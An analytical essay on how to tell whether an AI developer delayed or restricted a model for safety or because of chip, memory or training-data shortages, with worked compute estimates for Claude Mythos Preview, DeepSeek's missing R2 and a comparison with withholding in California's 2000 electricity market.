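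A company may have to pay in a lawsuit if it fails to mention a risk that comes true, but it pays nothing for listing a remote one, so lawyers list nearly everything. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that such sprawling lists are common. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* calls a typical registration statement a mixture of box-checking and sales pitch.

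In a developer's disclosures to investors, statements about what has happened are stronger evidence than warnings about what may happen. Anthropic warns that it may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers adequately if it cannot get enough compute or allocates it poorly. Almost any company that rents servers could give the warning about getting enough compute. The warning about allocation is more informative, because Anthropic concedes that its own decisions can cause a shortage. Its statement that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute is stronger evidence than either warning, since it describes the past and investors, who would expect unmet demand to lead to future sales, could sue if it were false.

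When a developer warns that something "could" happen, it may already have happened. In 2021 a US appeals court let shareholders proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had presented privacy failures as a possibility when it already knew of one.

The filing mostly discusses holding models back as something that might happen. Anthropic warns that some capabilities may be discovered only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense. It describes safety work as "resource-intensive" and says the work competes with compute and staff for limited funds, Wang and Soni reported. It also tells investors that continuous, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier". These passages show that Anthropic is under pressure both to release models and to hold them back, but they are too general to explain why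 any particular model was late.

### Is "too dangerous to release" just marketing?

Critics have called the warnings about GPT-2, and those about Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, advertising, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful. If they are right, we should expect the developer to promote the capability but describe the harm vaguely, give access to whoever pays most, and drop the restriction once the publicity fades or a rival catches up. Outside testers should find little unusual about the model. If the danger is the real reason for the restriction, the developer should be able to say what the harm is, and we should expect it to turn away paying customers and keep the model restricted even after it has spare chips.

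GPT-2 gives the critics some support. OpenAI got a lot of attention, its warnings were broad, and it released the full model within nine months. Anthropic also tells investors that it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI, so by its own account caution is partly a commercial strategy.

On the other hand, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement. They made the argument before they had a product to sell. A sceptic can answer that they also learned how much press the argument attracts.

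The prospectus is a better test because it is written for the investors the marketing is supposed to attract. Nolan considers its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, because Nolan compares the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's earlier statements. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. If talk of danger were mainly a way to attract investors, one would expect more of it in the prospectus than elsewhere, but Mowshowitz found less.

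The usual reply to the marketing theory is that holding a model back is too expensive to be a publicity stunt. Rodriguez argues that every week of waiting lets rivals win customers, investors and researchers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would have raised that by 10 percent, holding it back for eight weeks would cost roughly $1 billion in sales.

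The lost sales are a large sum, but a reputation for having the most powerful model could be worth more. Yeni Şafak put Anthropic's valuation at roughly $1.5 trillion in October, so the reputation would need to raise it by less than a tenth of one percent to outweigh the lost sales. The valuation could also fall if investors concluded that the company was falling behind.

The lost sales may also be much smaller than they look. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour running the old model and would earn $12 running the new one. If customers are queuing for the old model, the chip stays busy and the developer gives up only $2 an hour by waiting. If the chip would otherwise stand idle, the developer gives up the full $12, less the cost of running the chip. A restriction is therefore much stronger evidence of sincerity when the developer has spare chips, but developers rarely disclose this publicly.

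## Estimating whether there was enough compute to serve users

Developers rarely disclose how many spare chips they have, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can find out how many chips the developer was running at the time, convert that number into tokens per second, estimate how many tokens per second customers would have wanted, and compare the two. Each step can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the method is still useful because supply and demand sometimes differ by a factor of a hundred.

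### Counting the chips

Companies seldom publish chip counts, but they often publish how much electrical power their sites have, which limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for an Nvidia H100, including its share of the surrounding computing equipment, and about 2,090 watts for each chip in a newer GB200 system. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment can therefore run about 69,000 H100s or 48,000 of the newer chips. Each newer chip can do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Epoch AI converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same total arithmetic.

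When a company does not publish its power use, researchers can sometimes estimate it from satellite photographs. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a site indicate how much computing equipment is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes checking such estimates against permits for backup generators. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the electrical power of a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Some errors are larger. Epoch AI initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another.

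The database covers only about 46 percent of the world's AI compute (with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent). Even a perfect estimate for one building may not show how much compute a developer has, because cloud companies often keep secret which developer rents the building and how much of it that developer rents.

The best starting point for estimating a whole company's compute is the company's own statement. OpenAI disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to the first estimate to make the figure fairly trustworthy.

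Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100-equivalents (0.84 to 1.72 million), is weaker because it is based mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a direct competitor, wrote for its investors. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the gap these factors explain.

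A newer estimate can be made from financial filings, which show that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI puts typical long-term cloud prices in 2025 at $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for each H100-equivalent. At those prices, Anthropic's spending would pay for an average of 1.3 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents over the six months. The true number could be lower because the spending covers more than chip rental, or higher because Anthropic uses many Amazon and Google chips, which tend to be cheaper.

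Outage records are better for dating a compute shortage than for measuring its size. Developers' public status pages list the times when a service failed or slowed down, and repeated failures at busy hours suggest that the servers were full. But a faulty software update can lead to the same kind of entry, and a developer that limits customers' usage strictly enough can have a clean record even during a severe shortage.

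### Announced capacity and capacity switched on

An assessor needs the capacity that was running during the delay, which can be far below what the company had announced. In Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company listed these agreements together:

| Supplier | Size of the agreement | When Anthropic expected to use it |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts | Within the month |
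| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | No date given |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of infrastructure | No date given |

The first three rows add up to more than 10 gigawatts, but Anthropic expected only about 3 percent of that within the month. The total therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic had plenty of chips that month.

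Chip sales also overstate how much compute is in use. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running up to two quarters after they are sold. It estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had 3.42 million of them running. Google DeepMind could use perhaps 1.58 million, because Google rents many chips to other companies and needs others for its own products. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) therefore counts the compute a developer uses separately from the compute its parent company owns. Worldwide sales are even less informative about any one developer. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million from all suppliers.

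A supplier's accounts can show whether a cloud contract has started. Meta agreed to pay the cloud company CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported revenue of about $2 billion, and only two customers each accounted for more than 10 percent of it. Epoch AI is almost certain that those two were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was therefore paying at most 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, or about $800 million a year, so no more than about a third of the contracted capacity was in use.

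### Converting chips to tokens

The number of tokens a chip can produce varies greatly with the work. The chip has to process everything the customer sent before it can start the answer, and for each new token it has to read back stored data on all the earlier text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the time for each stage as either the time needed for the arithmetic or the time needed to move data in and out of memory, whichever is longer. Using speeds from manufacturers' data sheets gave results that were on average five times too high. After fitting the model to 111 real test runs, Epoch AI concluded that the chips achieved 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised memory speed.

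Epoch AI then estimated what 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could do with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns in training). Dividing its totals by the number of chips gives these rates:

| Length of request | Length of answer | Answer tokens per second, all chips | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 5,900 |
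| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 1,800 |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million | About 150 |

Longer requests alone cut the output fortyfold. A developer with enough chips for short chatbot questions may therefore have far too few when customers start submitting whole programming projects.

The developer can also serve more users by generating each user's answers more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* measured a larger Kimi model on another recent Nvidia chip. Each chip handled 7,855 tokens a second, counting both requests and answers, when every user received 30 tokens a second, but only 2,027 when every user received 200. A company that says it can't serve more customers may mean that it can't serve them at the speed it wants to offer.

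Conversion rates go out of date within months. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* reports that software changes alone roughly tripled the output of the same chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to serve AI agents (models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. An assessor who applied a rate from late 2026 to a delay in early 2026 would overstate what the developer could have supplied.

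### A worked example with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* committed up to $100 million in usage credits for this work, at $25 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $125 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Suppose that the participants spend all the credits on output, evenly over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

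$100 million ÷ $125 per million tokens = 800 billion tokens

800 billion tokens ÷ 8.64 million seconds = about 93,000 tokens per second

If each chip produces 100 output tokens a second, the programme needs about 930 chips, or 0.4 percent of the roughly 220,000 chips at the SpaceX site. At 10 tokens a second, it needs 9,300 chips, or 4 percent.

Measured rates can replace the assumed ones, although nobody outside Anthropic has published any for Mythos. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) estimates that Mythos is in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and uses Kimi K3 as a stand-in. The team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reports that Kimi K3 handled 11,800 tokens a second on each of 16 GB300 chips, among Nvidia's newest (vLLM, 2026).

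Nearly all of those tokens were input, most of which the system had already processed and stored. The test replayed real programming sessions, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* reports that the median request had 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. If that ratio held throughout, each chip produced about 37 output tokens a second. Calculating from vLLM's cost figures instead gives 54 to 140, depending on how much of the input the system had stored. At 37 to 140 output tokens a second per chip, the Mythos credits require 660 to 2,500 chips, or 0.3 to 1.1 percent of a 220,000-chip site.

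This calculation still leaves out input tokens, which also use up credits. An hour's work by the 16 chips would have cost $538 at the prices of Anthropic's Opus 5, according to vLLM. Mythos costs five times as much as Opus 5 for both input and output, so the same work would cost about $2,690 at its prices, assuming the same discount for stored input. Using up $100 million in 100 days would take about $41,700 of spending an hour, which would keep about 250 chips busy. Counting input lowers the estimate because customers who pay for input have less left to spend on output.

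The number of chips needed could rise again if the chips are older. The SpaceX site has about 1,360 watts per chip, which suggests most of its chips are from the H100's generation. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, an H200 from that generation handled only 70 tokens a second, while a GB300 handled 169 times as many. At the H200's rate, the credits would need 42,000 chips, about a fifth of the site. But the H200 test had only about one session running, and Quilici and colleagues note that engineers had not focused on tuning the software for these older chips. A developer with a valuable model would tune the software or use newer chips.

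The participants could also buy more than the credits covered, and their use would be heavier at some hours than others. Even so, if Anthropic had claimed it couldn't serve a group of this size, a shortage of chips would be a poor explanation.

### The same calculation for millions of users

None of this shows that Anthropic could have offered Mythos to everyone. According to reports that Epoch AI cites, Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 worth of tokens a day. A GB300 running Kimi K3 can process about $800 worth of tokens a day at Opus prices, enough for fewer than three engineers at that limit. A million engineers at that limit would need about 370,000 chips if their use were spread evenly over 24 hours, and more if most of them worked at the same time.

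Most people use far less. If each customer used $15 worth of tokens a day at the same prices, a million customers would need fewer than 19,000 chips, and it would take about 12 million customers to fill a site with 220,000 GB300s. The estimate depends on how many people would use the model and how heavily, which even the developer can only guess before the release.

Epoch AI has the same difficulty estimating demand for the whole world. It assumes that all software engineers who use AI daily use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, and gets a demand of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, a twentyfold range. Based on its indicators, demand appears to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size appears to be growing 3.4-fold. This makes shortages likely in general, but does not establish that a particular company had one in a particular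 month.

An assessor should carry a low and a high estimate through every step. If the lowest plausible capacity exceeds the highest plausible demand, a shortage did not cause the delay. If the highest plausible capacity is below the lowest plausible demand, the developer could not have served everyone, whatever it thought about safety. For the vetted organisations, even the low estimate of capacity exceeds the high estimate of demand, which rules out a shortage. For a public release of Mythos, the two ranges overlap, so the calculation cannot show whether there was enough compute.

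### When research takes the chips

A developer can have enough chips in total but too few assigned to customers. Epoch AI estimates that the half of OpenAI's compute used for research in 2025 was equivalent to about 900,000 H100s. If a company in that position needed another 50,000 H100-equivalents to launch a model, it could get them by cutting its research compute by less than 6 percent. If it said it had no chips for the launch, that would be true of the chips assigned to customers but misleading about the company as a whole.

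The comparison therefore needs two capacity figures: the chips already assigned to customers, and all the chips the developer could assign to them. If the second figure is too low, the shortage is real. If only the first is too low, the developer lacked the chips for both customers and research, and chose research. Under a strict definition it withheld the model, since it could have supplied it. But this choice alone isn't evidence of a safety decision or bad faith, because developers have business reasons to protect research.

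A developer can't reassign every chip from one use to another. Some chips are in data centres where a cloud partner sells the developer's models to its own customers, and the developer may have no control over those chips. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. Older chips may also suit research on small models better than serving the largest model.

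Changes over time in how a developer splits its compute between research and serving users can show how deliberate that split was. If the developer gave research a larger share in the weeks when it said it had too few chips to launch, its own decision caused much of the shortage. If the shares stayed the same while orders doubled, rising demand is the better explanation. Developers rarely publish these shares by month, so an assessor may have to ask for them.

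### A test from California's electricity market

Economists have studied a similar problem with power stations. In the summer of 2000, wholesale electricity prices in California were nearly 500 percent higher than in the same months of the two previous years. Scarcity could explain the increase, but so could companies keeping power stations idle to push prices up. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, Joskow and Kahn (2002) looked for power stations that were not producing even though they could run and the market price would have covered their running costs. The research was commissioned by Southern California Edison, a utility that had to buy electricity in this market.

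Joskow and Kahn selected the hours when the price exceeded the running costs of almost every gas-fired plant, including fuel and pollution permits. They excluded hours when congested power lines might have stopped southern plants from selling their output further north. This left 96 hours in June. In the southern part of the state, the plants they studied could produce 11,308 megawatts but averaged 7,394. The grid operator needed some plants to stand by in reserve, which could explain at most 1,326 megawatts of the difference, leaving nearly 2,600 unexplained.

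Breakdowns were the obvious innocent explanation for the missing output. Joskow and Kahn put that output at 24 percent of capacity in June, compared with a normal breakdown rate of about 7.5 percent. They then repeated the calculation using only plants that were producing something in a given hour, which excludes any plant that was completely shut down. The gap fell to 1,770 megawatts in June, not far above the reserve requirement, and to less than the requirement in August. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on whether the complete shutdowns were genuine breakdowns. Joskow and Kahn were suspicious of them because operators who are eager to produce can often keep a troubled plant running.

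Duke Energy's behaviour supports their suspicion. Duke had apparently sold about 90 percent of its output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher market price. Its southern plants ran at 94 percent of capacity in the 96 hours, while those of the other three owners ran at 63 percent. The other owners could profit from withholding when supply was tight. In Joskow and Kahn's example, a company with 3,000 megawatts shuts down half of it. The company gains $42,750 an hour if this raises the price by $36 per megawatt-hour, but loses $3,000 an hour if the price rises by only $3.

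Scott Harvey and William Hogan disputed these findings in several papers, including *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California* (2001). According to Joskow and Kahn, Harvey and Hogan pointed out that an earlier version of the analysis had mishandled daylight saving time and had used day-ahead prices instead of real-time prices, which reflect what plants actually did. Joskow and Kahn accepted both points and redid the analysis. Harvey and Hogan also argued that natural breakdowns could explain missing output, and that a plant should count as withheld only if running it would have been profitable in hindsight. Joskow and Kahn replied that no seller can be sure of a profit in advance.

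The two sides also disagreed about the comparison with Duke. Harvey and Hogan said another owner, AES, had sold the most output in advance but still had unusually many breakdowns. Joskow and Kahn answered that AES had in effect rented its plants to another company, Williams, which could profit from higher prices and later reached a settlement with federal regulators over alleged withholding that spring. They also complained that Harvey and Hogan raised doubts without offering their own estimates. That complaint is fair, but it does not improve the breakdown data.

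Assessors could compare possible and actual output for AI as they can for power plants, but they lack the data. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the hourly output of most large gas-fired plants, while nobody publishes the hourly use of AI chips, although some have proposed audited compute disclosure. Assessors would also have to subtract research compute before calling capacity idle, as they had to subtract reserves in California. But the California grid operator decided how much reserve it needed, whereas an AI developer sets its own research budget and can classify almost any amount of spare capacity as research compute.

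The price condition needs changing too. On vLLM's figures, a GB300 costs $2.31 an hour to own and run and does about $34 worth of work in that time at Opus 5 prices. Even if Anthropic's costs are several times higher, almost every chip would pass a test based on running costs. The relevant cost is again what the chip would otherwise earn running an older model or contribute through research.

AI developers also have different motives for withholding than electricity generators did. A Californian generator that shut down one plant immediately earned more from its others because the market price rose. AI developers mostly sell at published prices, so a shortage does not raise their income in the same way, although it may push some customers onto more expensive plans. Unlike the generators, they may also withhold a model because it is dangerous. If a developer had idle chips and could have served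 the model at a profit, then it could have supplied the model, but this evidence would not establish whether it held back for safety or for money.

The comparison with Duke, which faced the same market with a different incentive, may be the most useful part of Joskow and Kahn's method for AI. An assessor can similarly compare two developers whose models pose similar dangers, one with spare chips and one without. If the developer with spare chips restricts its model just as tightly, a shortage cannot explain its restriction, and the other developer's claim of a shortage needs stronger evidence.

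## Shortages of chips and training data

Before any question of serving capacity arises, a shortage of chips or training data can hold up the model itself.

### From silicon wafers to working data centres

The Taiwanese company TSMC prints an AI chip's arithmetic circuits on a silicon wafer. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to those circuits fast enough to keep them running. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply HBM in large quantities. TSMC then joins the circuits and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Server makers install the finished chips alongside ordinary processors, and the servers go into a building with enough power and cooling.

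Every chip needs all of these components, so the scarcest one limits output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component the four leading US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) use. Techsoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* and DRAMeXchange give figures for 2026 from the market research firm TrendForce.

| Part of the chain | Late 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |
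|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Factories were busy, but the four designers used only about 11 percent of advanced capacity and could outbid other customers for more | Likely to tighten as new AI chips move to a more advanced process |
| Packaging | Almost fully booked until early 2025, then easier | Shortfall expected to shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent |
| HBM | The four designers took nearly all of it in the second half of 2025 | All three suppliers effectively sold out |
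| Server assembly | No comparable figure | Short of ordinary processors in the second quarter |

Different buyers can be short of different things. In the second quarter of 2026, US cloud companies were stockpiling memory because they could not get enough processors to finish their servers. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his biggest problem was finding finished buildings close to power, and that he had chips he could not plug in. A worldwide memory shortage therefore doesn't show that a particular developer was waiting for memory.

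The memory shortage was still severe. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains that HBM competes for factory capacity with ordinary DRAM, the memory in phones and computers. Demand from AI therefore pushed up prices for everyone. One common DRAM chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4 percent, so almost all of the increase came from higher prices.

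Easing the memory shortage depends on new factories, which are not expected before 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. The same article reports that SK Hynix has sold out of memory through 2029. But according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, the company's long-term agreements cover only somewhat more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. "Sold out" is evidently used loosely, and a developer that can prepay 25 to 30 percent of a five-year contract may still find a seller.

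### Export controls and DeepSeek's missing model

The United States also limits Chinese developers by restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips, HBM and chipmaking equipment. A government can use export-control powers against a finished model too, but that is a matter of clearance. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The worldwide shortage can tighten the controls, because exporters who want a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

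DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Reuters reported that a successor, R2, would follow by May. DeepSeek never released a model under that name, and the press has given several explanations.

In June 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was not satisfied with R2's performance, according to techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress*. TechNode (2025) cited the same report but blamed R2's delay on US restrictions on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

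In August the Financial Times gave a more specific account, citing three unnamed people. Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out. The team could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference (running a finished model). *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) adds that the sources called this the main reason the new model missed its May launch. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) also mentions that data labelling took longer than planned.

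The H20 explanation fits the dates poorly. The US government restricted the chip in April 2025, when a model due in May should have been nearly finished. The H20 is also better at running models than at training them, so a shortage would mainly have hurt DeepSeek's ability to run R2 for users.

DeepSeek was not obviously short of chips for a single run either. TechNode says DeepSeek used 50,000 Nvidia chips to train R1. But DeepSeek reported only 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, the model it built R1 on, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). If all 50,000 chips were equally fast, they could have done that work in 56 hours. The 50,000 figure therefore probably covers all the chips DeepSeek could use, including those for experiments and for serving customers.

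A failed training run on unfamiliar chips explains a missed launch better, but "chip shortage" doesn't describe that cause well, because DeepSeek had Nvidia chips and went back to them. If the regulators had not encouraged the switch, DeepSeek might have trained on Nvidia chips from the start. The regulators would have had less reason to encourage the switch if the US had not restricted sales. Under the but-for test, the US and Chinese governments may both have caused the delay.

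Liang's dissatisfaction fits this account, since a disrupted training run can easily produce a disappointing model. Or he may have held back a working model for commercial reasons, because he thought it too weak to carry the R2 name. Some of the planned improvement may have reached users anyway. DeepSeek updated R1 in late May, bringing it level with the top models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage*. None of these explanations involves a safety decision.

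### What DeepSeek confirmed and what it did next

DeepSeek has confirmed a shortage of compute, but not the failed Huawei run. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) said that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that DeepSeek planned to use more in future. This is fairly good evidence, since companies seldom publish criticism of their own products. When DeepSeek previewed V4 on 24 April 2026, it blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity" for the limited availability of the larger version, V4-Pro, Baptista reported for Reuters. At the same launch, DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company.

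V4 was a much bigger effort than V3. The arithmetic in a training run grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses for each one. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. V4-Pro uses 49 billion and trained on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so its training took about three times as much arithmetic:

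(49 × 33) ÷ (37 × 14.8) = about 3

The two releases were 16 months apart. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow at least sixfold in 16 months. DeepSeek's training compute grew more slowly than that, as one would expect of a developer with limited chips. DeepSeek's own researchers estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

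Reports conflict on which chips were used to train V4. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that Huawei said its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and that DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had trained the new model on Huawei's Ascend chips. An unnamed US official has claimed that DeepSeek used Nvidia's most advanced chips despite export controls. If that is true, the controls limited DeepSeek less than they appear to on paper.

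Later events support the view that Huawei's chips were not ready in 2025 for the largest training runs. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reported that a Huawei-led team said in June 2026 it had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips. Post-training refines an existing model and usually takes much less compute than pre-training, the first stage of training. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, described Chinese chipmakers as successful at inference but still struggling with training.

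Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving a newer model, V4.1-Flash, to large numbers of users on Ascend 950 chips. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make the same chips the core hardware for training V5. That report also rests on unnamed sources, but the plan would hardly be a milestone if DeepSeek had been training its largest models on Ascend since 2025.

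### How a shortage of training data would look

Training a model takes data as well as chips. A common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies it to DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used. For V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, the rule gives 32 trillion, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Under this rule, a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and a hundred times as much computation.

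In 2024 Epoch AI researchers estimated that public text written by people amounted to about 300 trillion usable tokens, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. That November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were getting disappointing returns from their newest models, partly because good new data was hard to find. A month later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at a conference that data had peaked because there is only one internet.

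Progress did not halt generally after the disappointment. V4-Pro used about a ninth of the stock of text that Epoch AI estimates is available, although a model ten times its size would need slightly more than all of it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark scores still rose predictably with training compute. This suggests that returns have not flattened, but the pattern may not hold once developers run out of fresh text.

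Developers can also generate some of their training data. For V3.2, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 tasks for AI agents. To test their usefulness, DeepSeek trained an early version of the model on the synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of using software tools, while training only on search and coding tasks did not improve them. The tasks were hard enough to be useful for training. In a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12 percent at the first attempt and GPT-5 solved 62 percent. Generating such tasks and training on them takes compute, so a developer that uses them to make up for a shortage of human data may then run short of chips.

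The usual signs of a data shortage are ambiguous. Developers license more text when it is scarce, but also when they fear copyright lawsuits. Google's deal with the discussion site Reddit in early 2024, reportedly worth $60 million a year, could have served either purpose. Developers may also use synthetic data because it works well, not because they have run out of human-written text. Little or no improvement from larger training runs is better evidence of a shortage, provided the developer has ruled out errors in its training method.

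If several developers slow down at once, the assessor should look at what they share. A shortage of public text would affect companies that use different chips, including Google, which designs its own, but might not affect those with large private collections of text. A chip shortage would mainly affect companies with the same suppliers.

### Comparing developers and dates

Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 came out in July 2025, while DeepSeek's R2 was still missing, although all three companies were subject to the same US chip controls. Unless Moonshot and Z.ai had much better access to chips, the controls alone cannot explain why DeepSeek was late. They better explain the lag that Chinese developers share. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a widening gap between closed models and open ones, many of which are Chinese, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro matches newer Kimi and GLM models on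 agent tasks but is slightly behind the best closed ones. Chip supply probably accounts for much of this shared lag, while the failed Huawei run is the most likely reason that DeepSeek missed a May release.

Prices and waiting times can show whether a shortage began early enough to cause a delay. In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) raised its forecast for the fourth-quarter increase in DRAM prices from 8–13 percent to 18–23 percent. By late November the forecast was 45–50 percent, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). A surge that began that autumn could not have delayed a model due in May 2025.

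But a shortage can begin before prices rise. According to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*, buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers in May 2025, and Nvidia began negotiating HBM for 2026 at prices well below those of 2025. Epoch AI's figures show that the four US designers had already sharply increased their share of the world's HBM by then. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (2026) explains that annual contracts kept suppliers from raising prices as fast as market prices rose. Rising prices before a delay support the shortage explanation, but stable prices do not rule it out, so the assessor should also check delivery times and how far ahead suppliers have sold their output.

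The prices developers charge their own customers are less useful. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro at 24 yuan per million output tokens and said the price could fall sharply once more Huawei systems arrived. In May 2026 it made a cut to 6 yuan permanent but did not say whether chip supply was the reason, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported that DeepSeek raised some prices by as much as 1,100 percent in August. That increase applied to stored input, while output rose to 27 yuan at busy hours, 12.5 percent above the launch price. An assessor who saw only the cut could reach the opposite conclusion about DeepSeek's chip supply from one who saw only the increase.

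It also helps to check whether a developer with plenty of chips slowed down in the same period. OpenAI has far more compute than DeepSeek, but Parrack reports that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. If a smaller developer was also late in those months, a lack of chips is only one possible cause, and the assessor should ask whether that developer had similar setbacks. Of OpenAI's three kinds of setback, only the cancelled release could count as withholding a finished model.

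## What the form of a restriction shows about its cause

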